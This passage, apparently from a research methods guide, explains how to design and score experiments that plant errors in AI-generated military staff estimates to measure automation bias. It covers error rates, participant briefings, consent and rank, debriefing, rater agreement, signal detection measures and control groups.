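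People needed to look almost equally often whether a block contained two failures or seven, because each failure disappeared after ten seconds and gave no warning. By this standard, people with the constantly reliable routine looked too seldom. Their glances became less efficient over the first three blocks, as one would expect from growing complacency, but then improved, and by the eighth block they were close to those of the other groups. Bagheri and Jamieson take this as evidence against complacency, which should get worse with experience. They suggest that catching a failure rewards a person for looking, and that people with the constantly reliable routine got fewer rewards.

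Their standard, though, depends on a debatable choice to score monitoring by the percentage of failures missed, which makes missing both of two failures as bad as missing all seven. If every missed failure had been equally serious, people with the reliable routine should have looked at the gauges less often. The model therefore excludes by assumption part of Moray and Inagaki's objection. Moray and Inagaki are right to demand a standard, but it has to include how serious each error is.

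As a rough calculation for staff work, suppose checking a claim takes an officer two minutes and always exposes an error. The check is worth making if the error rate multiplied by the time an error would waste is more than two minutes. She should therefore check any claim that could waste more than 10 minutes if the error rate is 20 per cent, or more than 100 minutes if it is 2 per cent. If a false location would delay the convoy by three hours, she should check it at either rate. If a wrong vehicle count would waste half an hour, she should check it only with the tool that has the 20 per cent rate. If she skips the count with the more accurate tool and misses a planted error, her decision was still sensible. A location that could draw friendly artillery fire is worth checking at almost any error rate, because a mistake could do more than waste time.

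Experimenters should plant most of their errors in claims that would be worth an officer's time to check if the AI made errors at the rate being studied. Otherwise, a high acceptance rate may show only that officers were right not to spend time checking those claims.

### No single realistic rate

Military AI tools have no single error rate that experimenters could match when planting errors, because the rate depends on the tool, the task and the month. A single adjustment to an algorithm can change it sharply, as the Air Force's DASH 2 experiment suggested. A language model may copy fuel figures from a table almost perfectly and still choose poor routes. The rate also depends on how the experimenters split the text into claims.

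Published "hallucination rates" for language models don't settle how many errors to plant, because they measure different things. Some count only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and give the share on which it guessed wrongly instead of declining to answer. A model that answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest has a rate of 50 per cent. One that answers 50 per cent correctly and guesses wrongly on a tenth of the rest has a rate of only 10 per cent, yet both give wrong answers to 5 per cent of all questions. Such tests also usually ask for facts from memory, whereas an officer's tool is given the situation report and may make fewer mistakes, or different ones.

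Experimenters do best to treat the planted error rate as a condition of the experiment, like the time limit. If a headquarters has audited its tool on its own documents, they can include the error rate it found as one of the conditions.

### One error each, several rates or long sessions

An experimenter with 60 officers and a 40-claim estimate could plant one error per officer. The error rate is then 2.5 per cent, or lower if the officers first see a run of correct estimates. As in the single-failure studies, this gives the cleanest measure of what happens when a trusted tool fails. But it produces only 60 results, whereas eight errors per officer would produce 480. One result per officer also can't show which officers are consistently careful.

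An experiment can also vary the error rate between groups. Three groups of 20 officers could receive estimates with one, four or eight false claims, which gives rates of 2.5, 10 and 20 per cent. All three estimates would include the same false location near the end, and the experimenter would compare how many officers in each group catch it. This is better than comparing the groups' average detection rates, which would cover different errors. If 40 per cent catch the false location in the first group and 70 per cent in the third, the 30-point difference directly measures how much dense planting inflates detection.

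Even this comparison mixes the error rate with the number of errors officers have already met. The false location is the first group's first error and the third group's eighth. To separate the two effects, the first group would have to read eight times as much text, which leads to long sessions.

Only long sessions can show how the same officers treat many errors when the error rate is low. Updates of five claims each make these sessions bearable. At twenty updates a day, an officer sees 100 claims, so a 2 per cent error rate produces two errors a day and ten in a working week. Few units will lend 60 officers for a week, and the officers who take part will get tired and talk to each other. A long command-post exercise that is already planned may be the best opportunity, provided that the planted errors can't affect anything real.

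For most experiments with a few dozen officers, it seems best to give each group a different error rate and plant one error that every group sees. This design also shows whether a remedy still works when errors are rare. Suppose a checklist raises detection of the shared error by 30 percentage points when 20 per cent of claims are false, by 15 points at 10 per cent and by 5 points at 2.5 per cent. A commander whose tool is wrong 2 per cent of the time should then expect very little from the checklist, although an experiment that used only the highest rate would have shown a large benefit. With so few officers in each group, only a large difference like this would show up clearly. The calculation of how many officers are needed belongs with the scoring.

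## Deciding what participants are told

Suppose a logistics officer reviews an AI supply estimate that contains four planted errors. If the experimenters have told her there are four, she will probably check it line by line until she has found four. If they have said nothing, she may read it as she would any other estimate with orders due in an hour. Detection rates for the same document could therefore differ widely. Awareness means what participants know or suspect about the presence, number and purpose of planted errors, and experimenters control it mainly through the briefing.

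| Briefing | What it mainly measures | Real situation it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| **No mention of errors** | Whether officers check without a prompt | A tool that a headquarters has used for months and no longer discusses |
| **General warning:** "The AI can be wrong" | Whether they check after a routine warning | A chatbot with a disclaimer under the text box |
| **Stated error rate:** "About 1 claim in 20 is wrong" | Whether they match their checking to the tool's reliability | A tool that the headquarters has audited |
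| **Open disclosure:** "We have planted errors in this estimate" | Whether they can find errors when they look for them | A formal review of a new tool, or a training exercise |

The gap between the first and last briefings helps estimate how many officers could find an error but ordinarily wouldn't. If 80 per cent catch a false location after open disclosure and 35 per cent catch it when nobody has mentioned errors, that group is 45 per cent of officers, and a better search function may do little for them. Some of the gap could come from officers challenging more of everything once they expect errors, so the scoring has to separate that from better detection.

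Participants who are told nothing about planted errors may still know that AI makes mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They then saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Most officers have also seen a chatbot disclaimer. Experimenters who don't disclose the errors should at least record what training participants have had.

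A stated error rate can reveal the number of errors. An officer who is told that 1 claim in 20 is wrong may stop checking a 40-claim estimate once she has found two errors. It is better to state the rate across many estimates and let the number of errors in each one vary. The rate must also be true of the whole set. Otherwise, the experimenters have lied to her and are measuring her response to a false rate. If they compare several error rates and tell each group its own, they can't separate the effect of encountering more errors from the effect of expecting more.

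A general warning seems the best default for most staff experiments, because users of fielded tools usually get one. Telling a smaller group openly that errors have been planted then shows how many of the errors officers could have found.

### Warning people and showing them

Many people in the space-capsule experiments followed wrong advice despite a general warning. Two earlier studies from the same Berlin laboratory, both published in 2008, tested whether people learn more from seeing a failure than from hearing that one is possible.

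Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained engineering students on an earlier version of the capsule simulation and warned all of them to cross-check the aid. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected. The other half saw the aid work perfectly. All the students then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid missed the 10th and 13th faults and misdiagnosed the 14th.

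At the first miss, 80 per cent of the students who had only heard the warning failed to act in time, compared with 18.2 per cent of those who had seen the aid miss faults before. The groups were tiny (about 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11), but the difference is large enough to be convincing. Experiencing that first miss prepared the warned students better than the warning had, and at the second miss their failure rate fell to 22.2 per cent, against 18.2 per cent for the other group.

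However, the students who had seen missed faults were no better at rejecting the wrong diagnosis. Seventeen of the 23 students in the analysis (74 per cent) followed it, in almost equal proportions in the two groups. The students who had seen misses looked at more readings while no alarm was showing, about 19 a minute compared with 14, but they checked the aid's diagnosis no more thoroughly than the others did. They had learned that the aid could miss faults, which is different from learning that its diagnoses could be wrong.

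In the other study, some participants saw false diagnoses in training and the rest only heard that failures might occur. Manzey and colleagues report that 21 per cent of participants followed the first wrong diagnosis in the main session, and that people who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to skip checks. The kind of failure people had seen cannot explain the whole difference between 21 and 74 per cent, so something else about the two studies must also have differed. Even if everyone who followed the first wrong diagnosis had been in the warned-only group, the rate in that group would be about 42 per cent, assuming equal groups.

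In a staff experiment, showing an example of a failure in the briefing affects which errors participants look for. An officer who has just watched the tool misplace a company will check grid squares but may still sign an estimate that leaves out a closed bridge. Experimenters who want to demonstrate a failure should either demonstrate every kind they plan to test or report results for the demonstrated kinds separately.

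### Instructions to verify

Ordering people to check may not be enough, whether the order comes from an experimenter or a commander. Skitka tested such orders with 144 students in the simulated flying task, some working alone and some in two-person crews. The experimenters told one group that they could verify the computer's directives against the gauges and map, and a second group that they must. They told a third group that they must verify, and also taught them about people's tendency to over-rely on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every directive.

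Out of six wrong directives, the group that could verify followed an average of 3.84, the group that had to verify followed 3.31, and the group that learned about the typical errors followed 2.59. Only the explanation of typical errors made a statistically reliable difference, with participants following about a third fewer wrong directives than the first group. The "Verify" prompt and the second crew member had no detectable effect. Nothing the experimenters tried reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

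The explanation reduced commission errors without preventing them, and it didn't help professionals, so that result is compatible with the 2010 review's conclusion that training can't prevent automation bias. In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline crews similar training and prompts in a flight simulator and found no effect from either. Perhaps the pilots already believed that they verified everything, as many staff officers probably do.

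The evidence on accountability is also mixed. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), 181 students did the flying task. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than those accountable for something else or for nothing. But in a study of airline pilots by Mosier and colleagues, imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this was an analysis after the fact, and conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more.

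These findings matter even to experimenters who aren't studying accountability. Unlike an officer who signs an estimate in front of her commander, anonymous volunteers in a laboratory aren't accountable for their estimates. The briefing should therefore tell every group, in the same words, who will see their work and whether they will have to defend it. Telling participants "we are timing you" could produce a quite different detection rate from telling them "we will ask you to justify your figures", even though neither statement mentions an error.

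### Warnings on chatbots

For most officers, the general warning will be a line of small print. Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested such a warning on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three cases and then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the other diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9 per cent of the time with a prominent warning and 15.3 per cent of the time without one.

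The title is slightly stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers deliberately made every case ambiguous, so a student who changed her mind wasn't necessarily making a mistake. The students also took so little of the advice that a warning could not have reduced it much. The confidence interval is wide enough to include a warning that halved the odds of a change and one that more than doubled them. The warning had no obvious effect on how far students took the advice, and the experiment didn't measure whether they caught errors.

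Other recent studies, mostly in less closely related areas, had similar results. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 writers had to acknowledge pop-ups, some of which warned that AI might make their political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often the writers edited the AI's text. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) compared disclaimers on AI, financial and medical information. Some readers took the AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence. Participants who saw a banner at the top of the page rated its influence at 3.11, while those who saw no disclaimer gave a rating of 3.12, so either the banner did nothing or people can't report what influenced them.

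Users seem to prefer a specific instruction to a vague one. Respondents to the survey in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) mostly already knew that AI makes mistakes. They disliked being told so repeatedly and responded better to phrases such as "verify results". People may not act on a phrase they like, however, and the word "Verify" had no effect on Skitka's students.

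Blanchard and colleagues conclude from their review that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures researchers have tried. In one experiment they cite, a warning lowered people's trust in AI as a source but didn't make them less susceptible to the particular falsehoods it produced. In another, with 400 participants, three measures, including a standing disclaimer, reduced overreliance in some conditions but generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad. Describing where an AI tends to fail looks more promising, and in one study such descriptions helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. This fits Skitka's result and suggests a useful variant of the general warning, such as "The tool sometimes uses an outdated report for unit locations." That would resemble a headquarters where staff pass on what they have learned about the tool.

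People seldom question whether what they are reading is true unless something prompts them to. Blanchard and colleagues cite research that found this in ordinary conversation, and they recommend measuring scepticism, verification and reliance separately. An officer may doubt a figure and not check it, check it and miss the error, or find the error and leave it in.

Repeated bad advice may not trigger doubt. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model in five short conversations. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, an always-helpful model persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and an always-wrong one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, so the wrong model persuaded people at least as often as the helpful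 one. The questions were hard and the researchers had forbidden outside sources, so participants could judge only the argument. Officers given a source packet can do better if they consult it.

### How participants work it out

Participants can realise that errors have been planted whatever the briefing says. An absurd figure may be enough to reveal it, which is one reason to remove blatant errors in the pilot. How much a single obvious mistake changes later behaviour is less certain. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, participants moved their estimates on the next task in 10.7 per cent of cases after an apparently obvious AI mistake and in 22.0 per cent of other cases. But these mistakes were concentrated among people who seldom moved their estimates in general. After the researchers adjusted for that and other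 differences, the gap shrank to 0.7 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant.

Sixty captains on the same course will also talk to each other, and the first to finish will mention that the AI put B Company in the wrong place. The simplest countermeasure is to test everyone at the same time. If that's impossible, the experimenters can ask officers not to discuss the task until a given date, and give different officers different errors of similar difficulty. Varying the errors also helps expose leaks. If an officer strikes out a correct location without opening the situation report, and the previous day's group was given a false location for the same unit, the officer has probably been tipped off. A detection rate that rises from the first day to the last can also indicate a leak.

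Participants can learn more from the paperwork than experimenters expect. A consent form headed "Detecting planted errors in AI-generated estimates" is open disclosure, whatever the briefing says afterwards. A recruitment email about "automation bias", a file called estimate_errors_v3, or a public study registration that participants can easily find has the same effect. Experimenters can use a true but broad title, such as "How staff officers use AI in supply planning", and keep the registration private until they have finished collecting data. Questions about errors and trust belong at the end, because a questionnaire on AI mistakes before the task would warn participants to look for them.

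Jones and colleagues' consent form is a good template. They told participants that the study required some deception, without saying what it concerned, and promised a full debriefing. Participants who got no feedback were still persuaded by the wrong model almost half the time, so the statement about deception evidently didn't make them reject the model's advice. It may have made them somewhat warier, but only a comparison group that didn't see the statement could show this.

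### Asking who suspected

The experimenters find out what participants suspected in a debriefing that moves from open questions to direct ones. If they begin with "Did you realise that we had planted errors?", many officers will say yes, some because they did and some because nobody likes to admit that they were fooled. A workable order is:

1. What do you think this study was about?
2. Did anything in the task or the AI estimate seem odd? What, and when did you notice?
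3. How accurate was the AI? Did you change the way you checked it at any point, and why?
4. Did you think that anyone had put mistakes in the estimate on purpose? When did you first think so?
5. Had you heard anything about the study before you started?

Officers answer each question in writing before they see the next and can't go back to revise. The experimenter explains the planted errors only after officers have answered every question. Someone outside the officers' chain of command should run the session, and whoever codes the answers shouldn't know which errors each officer caught.

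The fourth question still suggests to participants that mistakes may have been deliberate. To measure this effect, the experimenters can ask the same question of officers who received an estimate with no planted errors. If 30 per cent of them say they suspected deliberate mistakes, a figure of 35 per cent among officers who received planted errors is very weak evidence that the errors themselves raised suspicion.

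Excluding suspicious officers because they no longer represent ordinary users can lower the measured detection rate, since catching an error is one of the things that makes people suspicious. Suppose 40 of 100 officers catch the false location, and half of those 40 then suspect that it was planted. Of the 60 who missed it, six are suspicious for other reasons. Excluding all 26 leaves 74 officers, 20 of whom caught the error, so the detection rate falls from 40 to 27 per cent although nobody behaved any differently.

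Excluding suspicious officers also biases comparisons between groups. If a checklist helps officers find errors, it will also make more of them suspicious, so excluding those officers removes some of the checklist's successes. Random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, but they are no longer alike after the exclusions. The main analysis should therefore include everyone, and a second analysis should leave out the suspicious officers to show how much the result depends on them. Excluding people for something they knew beforehand, such as a tip from a colleague, is safe only if the experimenters ask about it before assigning them to groups. A neutral question such as "What have you heard about this session?" is enough.

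### Fictional threats in airport screening

Airports tell screeners that some of the threats they see will be fictional, but not which bags will contain them. Threat image projection software in the X-ray machine inserts a picture of a gun, a knife or a bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, she sees a message that the threat was fictional, and she examines the real image again before letting the bag through. If she misses the threat, she sees a message about that too. Screeners also know that their employer records their scores.

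A headquarters could do something similar with AI estimates during a long exercise. The experimenters would tell everyone that the software occasionally inserts a false claim, but not when, so they would not need a cover story. Over several months, each officer would encounter enough errors to get a useful individual score. The experimenters would need a large stock of errors, because officers would soon recognise a repeated invented paragraph, just as screeners can come to recognise a repeated picture of a pistol.

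The resulting detection rate would show how officers perform when they know they are being tested, but not how they treat a tool they have no reason to doubt. Feedback after every inserted error also trains people, as bursts of frequent targets did in the visual search experiments, so the scores would reflect the programme as well as the officers' ordinary habits. This training effect may be an excellent reason for a commander to adopt the programme, but it makes the scores a poor measure of everyday reliance.

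Text is also harder to take back than a picture. A baggage scanner can remove a fictional gun from the image before the bag moves on, but an officer may copy a false grid square into an email within seconds. The software would have to block copying and exporting from the estimate until it had revealed and corrected the planted claim. The method should be used only in exercises, not in live operations, until somebody has shown that such a block works.

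### Consent and rank

Airport screeners accept fictional threats as part of their job, but an experiment meant to produce general knowledge is research. In the US Defense Department, such research falls under the federal rules for human subjects (32 CFR part 219). A separate statute, 10 USC 980, bars the department from funding research with a person as an experimental subject without advance informed consent, with narrow exceptions. A commander therefore can't authorise researchers to put false claims into a staff's working tool and observe how the staff respond.

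People can consent to an experiment that deceives them. Under part 219, brief and harmless behavioural experiments on consenting adults can be exempt from most of the requirements. If the experiment deceives participants about its nature or purpose, it is exempt only if they agreed beforehand to be unaware of the truth or misled about it. Otherwise, an ethics board can approve a consent form that leaves something out if the risk is minimal, the research couldn't practicably be done without the omission, and the omission doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. The board must also ensure that participants get the missing information afterwards where appropriate.

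Withholding information from participants is easier to justify than lying to them. Experimenters can truthfully say, "We can't explain the full purpose until the end." Falsely saying "Our staff have checked this estimate" would change what the experiment measures, because an officer who relies on a colleague's word is not over-relying on an AI. Experimenters rarely need such a lie, and officers who discover it may doubt the next briefing they get from the same headquarters.

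Rank makes consent harder to trust, because few captains will decline when a colonel invites a room of them to volunteer. DoD Instruction 3216.02, the department's policy on human subjects, prohibits superiors from influencing subordinates' decisions about taking part and from being present during recruitment and consent. It also requires an independent ombudsman if the research carries more than minimal risk and recruitment takes place in a group. Experimenters should offer people who decline an equally acceptable alternative activity and avoid giving the commander a list of their names.

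Researchers also need to protect participants' scores. An officer who sent a simulated convoy to an empty field has done nothing wrong, but her rating officer might remember it when evaluating her. Researchers can promise to give the unit only group results, store names separately from scores, and refuse requests for individual scores. Without that promise, the experiment becomes an unannounced inspection, and officers will check the estimate as they would during one.

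The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to explain a deception as early as is feasible, preferably when a person finishes and at the latest when data collection ends. They must also let participants withdraw their data. Experimenters can delay the explanation if early finishers would otherwise warn the rest. Withdrawals can distort the results, since officers who missed an error have more reason to withdraw. If 30 of 60 officers accept a false location and six of those 30 withdraw, the acceptance rate falls from 50 to 44 per cent. Experimenters can't refuse these requests, but they can report how many people withdrew from each group.

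### Correcting the errors and containing them

Delaying the explanation conflicts with the duty to correct what officers have learned. A false fuel total for an imaginary company does no harm after the session, but an invented rule that a convoy may skip route reconnaissance could get somebody killed if an officer remembers it a year later and forgets where she read it. Experimenters should therefore correct false doctrine before participants leave, even if they explain the rest of the study later. If the correction could reveal too much to later participants, experimenters should test everyone at once or avoid planting errors in doctrine.

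The correction should tell officers that paragraph 4-87 doesn't exist, what the manual does require, and why, with the real page open in front of them. People often go on using false information when they are told only that it's false. Each officer can then apply the correct rule to a new convoy to check whether the correction has worked. Everyone needs this, including officers who rejected the false rule, since some may have done so on a hunch. A one-page list of every planted claim and its correct version gives them something to consult later.

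The false documents also have to stay out of operational files. If an officer saves the estimate to a shared drive, a colleague or the headquarters' own AI tool may find it months later, and the tool could then quote the invented rule with a genuine-looking reference. The safest arrangement is a separate network with fictional units and places, no printing, and no way to copy text out. Every page, true or false, should carry the usual exercise markings, so that the markings don't show which claims are wrong. Each file should contain a unique string of characters that administrators can search for. When the session ends, the experimenters delete the files, search the shared drives and mailboxes for that string, and send a correction to anyone who received a copy.

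## Scoring detection and acceptance

An AI estimate gives B Company's fuel requirement as 8,000 litres, but the packet shows 24,000. One officer writes "check this" beside the figure and signs the estimate without changing it. Another deletes the sentence. A third changes the figure to 20,000. Whether each officer counts as having caught the error depends on the scoring rules, so the experimenters should write those rules before they see any results.

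An officer notices an error when she realises that something is wrong with the claim. She challenges it when she marks, disputes or questions it where others can see, and corrects it when she replaces it with an answer that the answer key allows. She accepts it if it is still in the product she signs. Researchers can't observe noticing directly, so they have to calculate the detection rate from challenges and corrections.

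| What the officer does with "8,000 litres" | Detected? | Corrected? | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Changes it to 24,000** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Changes it to 20,000** | Yes | No | No, but the company is still short |
| **Writes "check this" and signs** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Tells a colleague it looks low and signs** | Only if someone recorded the remark | No | Yes |
| **Deletes the sentence without comment** | Unclear | No | No |
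| **Leaves it alone** | No | No | Yes |

The detection and acceptance rates therefore don't have to add up to 100 per cent. An officer who voices a doubt but keeps the figure has detected the error and also accepted it, since the convoy will still bring 8,000 litres.

Experiments that let people answer "not sure" need a rule for scoring those answers. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, reported them but left them out of its main calculation. In an experiment with planted errors, the choice of rule can change the detection rate a lot. If 20 of 40 officers challenge an error, 10 accept it and 10 are unsure, the rate is 67 per cent when the unsure officers are excluded, 50 per cent when they count as misses and 75 per cent when they count as catches. The safest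 approach is to count only clear challenges as detections in the main analysis and publish the other two figures beside it.

Researchers have scored wrong corrections in opposite ways. Skitka wanted to know whether people were watching, so when the computer in her first study failed to announce an event, she counted any response from the student, right or wrong, as proof that the student had noticed it. Manzey and colleagues wanted to know whether participants could fix the fault, so they counted a diagnosis as correct only if the first repair order was the right one. A staff experiment can report both whether officers noticed the error and whether they corrected it properly. If the error is in a number, it can also report how much of the harm remains. The officer who writes 20,000 leaves the company 4,000 litres short, whereas the planted error would have left it 16,000 litres short.

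Silent deletions are harder to score, because officers also cut sentences to save space. The experimenters can give half the officers the false version of the sentence and half the true version. If 25 per cent delete the false one and 10 per cent delete the true one, the error probably raised the deletion rate by about 15 percentage points. This comparison estimates the effect across the group, but it can't show why a particular officer deleted the sentence.

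An officer can also challenge a false claim for the wrong reason. She might think that B Company has 45 vehicles instead of 40 and change 8,000 to 9,000, without seeing that the figure covers only one day. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted a "right-reason hit" only when a reviewer named the requirement that the planted error violated. Its reviewers were language models, which had to give a reason for every decision. Officers who have to justify each challenge may make fewer of them, so it is better to ask for reasons after they have signed.

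### Raters and checking logs

A comment such as "confirm with the company?" might be a challenge or a routine courtesy. Two raters should code every response separately, without knowing which group the officer was in. A rater who knows that an officer had a checklist may read her vague comments more generously.

The raters should also do their first pass without the answer key. They see each claim with the officer's response and decide only whether she challenged it. Without the key, they can't count a reply like "confirm?" as a challenge when the claim is false but as a courtesy when it is true. They then use the key to judge her corrections.

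High agreement between raters can be misleading when officers leave most claims alone. Suppose two raters agree on 90 per cent of responses, and each codes 10 per cent as challenges. By chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. That is mediocre, so the experimenters should probably clarify the rules and have all the responses coded again. A third rater can settle the remaining disagreements, but the published kappa should be calculated before that step.

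A log of opened documents helps to explain the scores. In the space-capsule experiments, Manzey and colleagues worked out in advance which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis. They then calculated what share of these each participant had opened before ordering the first repair, since anything opened later couldn't have informed that decision. In the first experiment, participants completed 97.6 per cent of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1 per cent for the most complex, which also required them to adjust the system and watch what happened.

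A staff experiment already has most of what it needs for such a log, because the answer key lists the page that settles each claim. The log is most useful when it conflicts with the score. An officer who corrects the fuel figure without opening the annex may have known the answer, spotted a contradiction elsewhere or heard about the error from a colleague. The log can also help explain silent deletions, since an officer who opens the annex and deletes the sentence ten seconds later probably did so because she noticed the error, not to save space. But the log records only on-screen activity, so it misses cases where an officer checks a printed copy or remembers a figure she saw an hour earlier.

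### Scoring the correct claims

In an invented example, 20 officers each judge ten claims from an AI, two wrong and eight right. This gives 40 judgments of wrong claims and 160 of right ones. Another 20 officers judge the same claims after a warning that the AI can make mistakes.

| | Unwarned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong claims challenged** | 24 of 40 (60%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| **Right claims challenged** | 16 of 160 (10%) | 48 of 160 (30%) |
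| **All claims handled correctly** | 168 of 200 (84%) | 144 of 200 (72%) |

The warning raised detection of planted errors from 60 to 80 per cent, but the warned officers also challenged three times as many correct claims and handled fewer claims correctly overall. An experimenter who scored only the planted errors would miss the last two effects.

The overall figure has a weakness too, because it depends on the share of claims that are wrong. If half the claims had been wrong and the officers had behaved the same way, the unwarned group would have handled (60 + 90) / 2 = 75 per cent correctly and the warned group (80 + 70) / 2 = 75 per cent, so the warning would have seemed to make no difference.

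The warning prevents eight missed errors and causes 32 additional false challenges, so it is worth having if a missed error does more than four times as much harm as a false challenge. If each false challenge wastes 15 minutes, a missed error has to lose more than an hour. An error that sends a convoy to the wrong grid square probably loses more than that, but a misspelt place name doesn't.

A high detection rate can coexist with many false rejections, and Chen and colleagues found an extreme case. They gave five language models 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant. The recommendation either met all of the user's requirements or violated one of them, and a customer review on the screen always exposed the violation. The researchers varied how much detail the assistant gave about its own checking and whether each review named the restaurant it described. The models caught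 at least 99 per cent of the errors at every level of detail. But as the assistant's account grew longer, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58 to 96 per cent. Naming the restaurant on each review sharply reduced these false rejections but didn't eliminate them. Officers may well react differently to a long account, but a study that scored only their responses to planted errors could not detect an effect of this kind.

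### Discrimination and willingness to challenge

The warned officers may have become better at telling wrong claims from right ones, or just more inclined to challenge every claim. Signal detection theory, developed for tasks such as reading radar screens, measures each of these separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who supervise AI.

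The theory assumes that every claim arouses some amount of suspicion. Wrong claims arouse more on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the officer challenges any claim that exceeds her threshold. Let H be the share of wrong claims she challenges and F the share of right ones. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas:

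- Discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Threshold: c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means the officer challenges right and wrong claims equally often. A higher c means she needs more suspicion before she challenges a claim.

For the unwarned officers, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 1.53 and c is 0.51. For the warned officers, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.30) is −0.52, so d′ is 1.37 and c is −0.16. The warning made officers much more willing to challenge, and their discrimination fell slightly.

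The fall in discrimination is too small to distinguish from chance with this many officers. Even if all the judgments were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the change in d′ would run from a fall of about 0.85 to a rise of about 0.5. The change in c is much clearer, with an interval from about −1.0 to −0.3.

The fall also depends on the bell curves, which may not suit staff work. Suppose instead that an officer looks up some claims, always judges those correctly, and guesses about the rest. The share she looks up is then H − F, which is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 for the unwarned group and 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for the warned group. Under this model, both groups checked half the claims, and the warning only raised the share of unchecked claims that they challenged on a hunch, from 20 to 60 per cent. Neither model is clearly right for a supply estimate, where an officer can settle a grid square by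 looking at the situation report, but an odd fuel figure may only seem wrong to her. The checking log can help experimenters choose between the models. They should publish the four raw counts in any case, so that readers can apply whichever model they prefer.

Scores for individual officers are much less reliable. An officer who challenges both of her wrong claims and none of her eight right ones has H = 1 and F = 0, for which the formulas give infinity. Chen and colleagues and *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* both use a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of challenges and 1 to the number of claims. Her H becomes 2.5 / 3 and her F 0.5 / 9, for a d′ of about 2.6. If she had judged 20 wrong and 80 right claims without error, the same correction would give about 4.5. Individual scores are therefore comparable only between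 officers who judged the same numbers of claims, and with two wrong claims each they are weak evidence about any one officer.

Published values of c also need care, because researchers define the signal differently. A negative c means a tendency to reject the work under review in Chen and colleagues' paper, but a tendency to accept the advice in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models how people take advice from an AI. That paper also shows that the best threshold depends on how accurate the AI is relative to the person. Leaning neither way is best when they are about equally accurate, but when the AI is more accurate, the person does better by accepting more of its advice.

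Benk and Miller's experiment shows that people's thresholds can shift while their accuracy hardly changes. They asked 290 participants whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some participants worked alone, and others got help based on GPT-4 output that was right 70 per cent of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But the three groups that received recommendations had thresholds between 0.19 and 0.34 lower than the group without AI, so they needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their thresholds were no different. Participants were looking for a theme rather than an AI error, so the experiment doesn't show that recommendations make people less willing to challenge an AI.

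### Unaided controls

People also make mistakes without AI, and only an unaided control group shows how many. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) compared airline crews using electronic and paper checklists in a simulated engine emergency. Seventy-five per cent of the crews with an electronic checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 per cent of those with paper. This suggests that the electronic checklist accounted for about 50 percentage points of the errors, and the confusing emergency for the other 25.

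Those percentages may come from very few crews. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes what seems to be the same simulation, with two electronic checklists, a paper control and only 12 crews in total. If each checklist had four crews, the percentages represent three crews out of four against one out of four. With groups that small, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large, in either direction, about half the time. The experiment is a good example of how to use a control group, but it is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

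Mosier and colleagues also compared crews who worked from memory with crews who worked from the checklist. They concluded that working from memory could discourage people from gathering information too, as could a checklist that led crews to rely on its account of the aircraft's state. An unaided group therefore isn't necessarily careful.

Skitka's first study, published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999, had a larger control group, with about 40 students in each group. Students with the computer missed far more of the six events it failed to announce than students without it. Skitka did not compare the groups on the six wrong recommendations. She argued that people can follow wrong advice only if they have an adviser, so she reported those errors as a baseline for the aided group alone.

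That makes sense for her task, in which the computer might tell a student to reset a gauge that was working normally. Students without a computer had no reason to touch it. In staff work, however, an unaided officer can also put B Company in the wrong grid square. The control group should therefore do the whole task from the packet, and the raters should count how many of its members make the same error that the experimenters planted.

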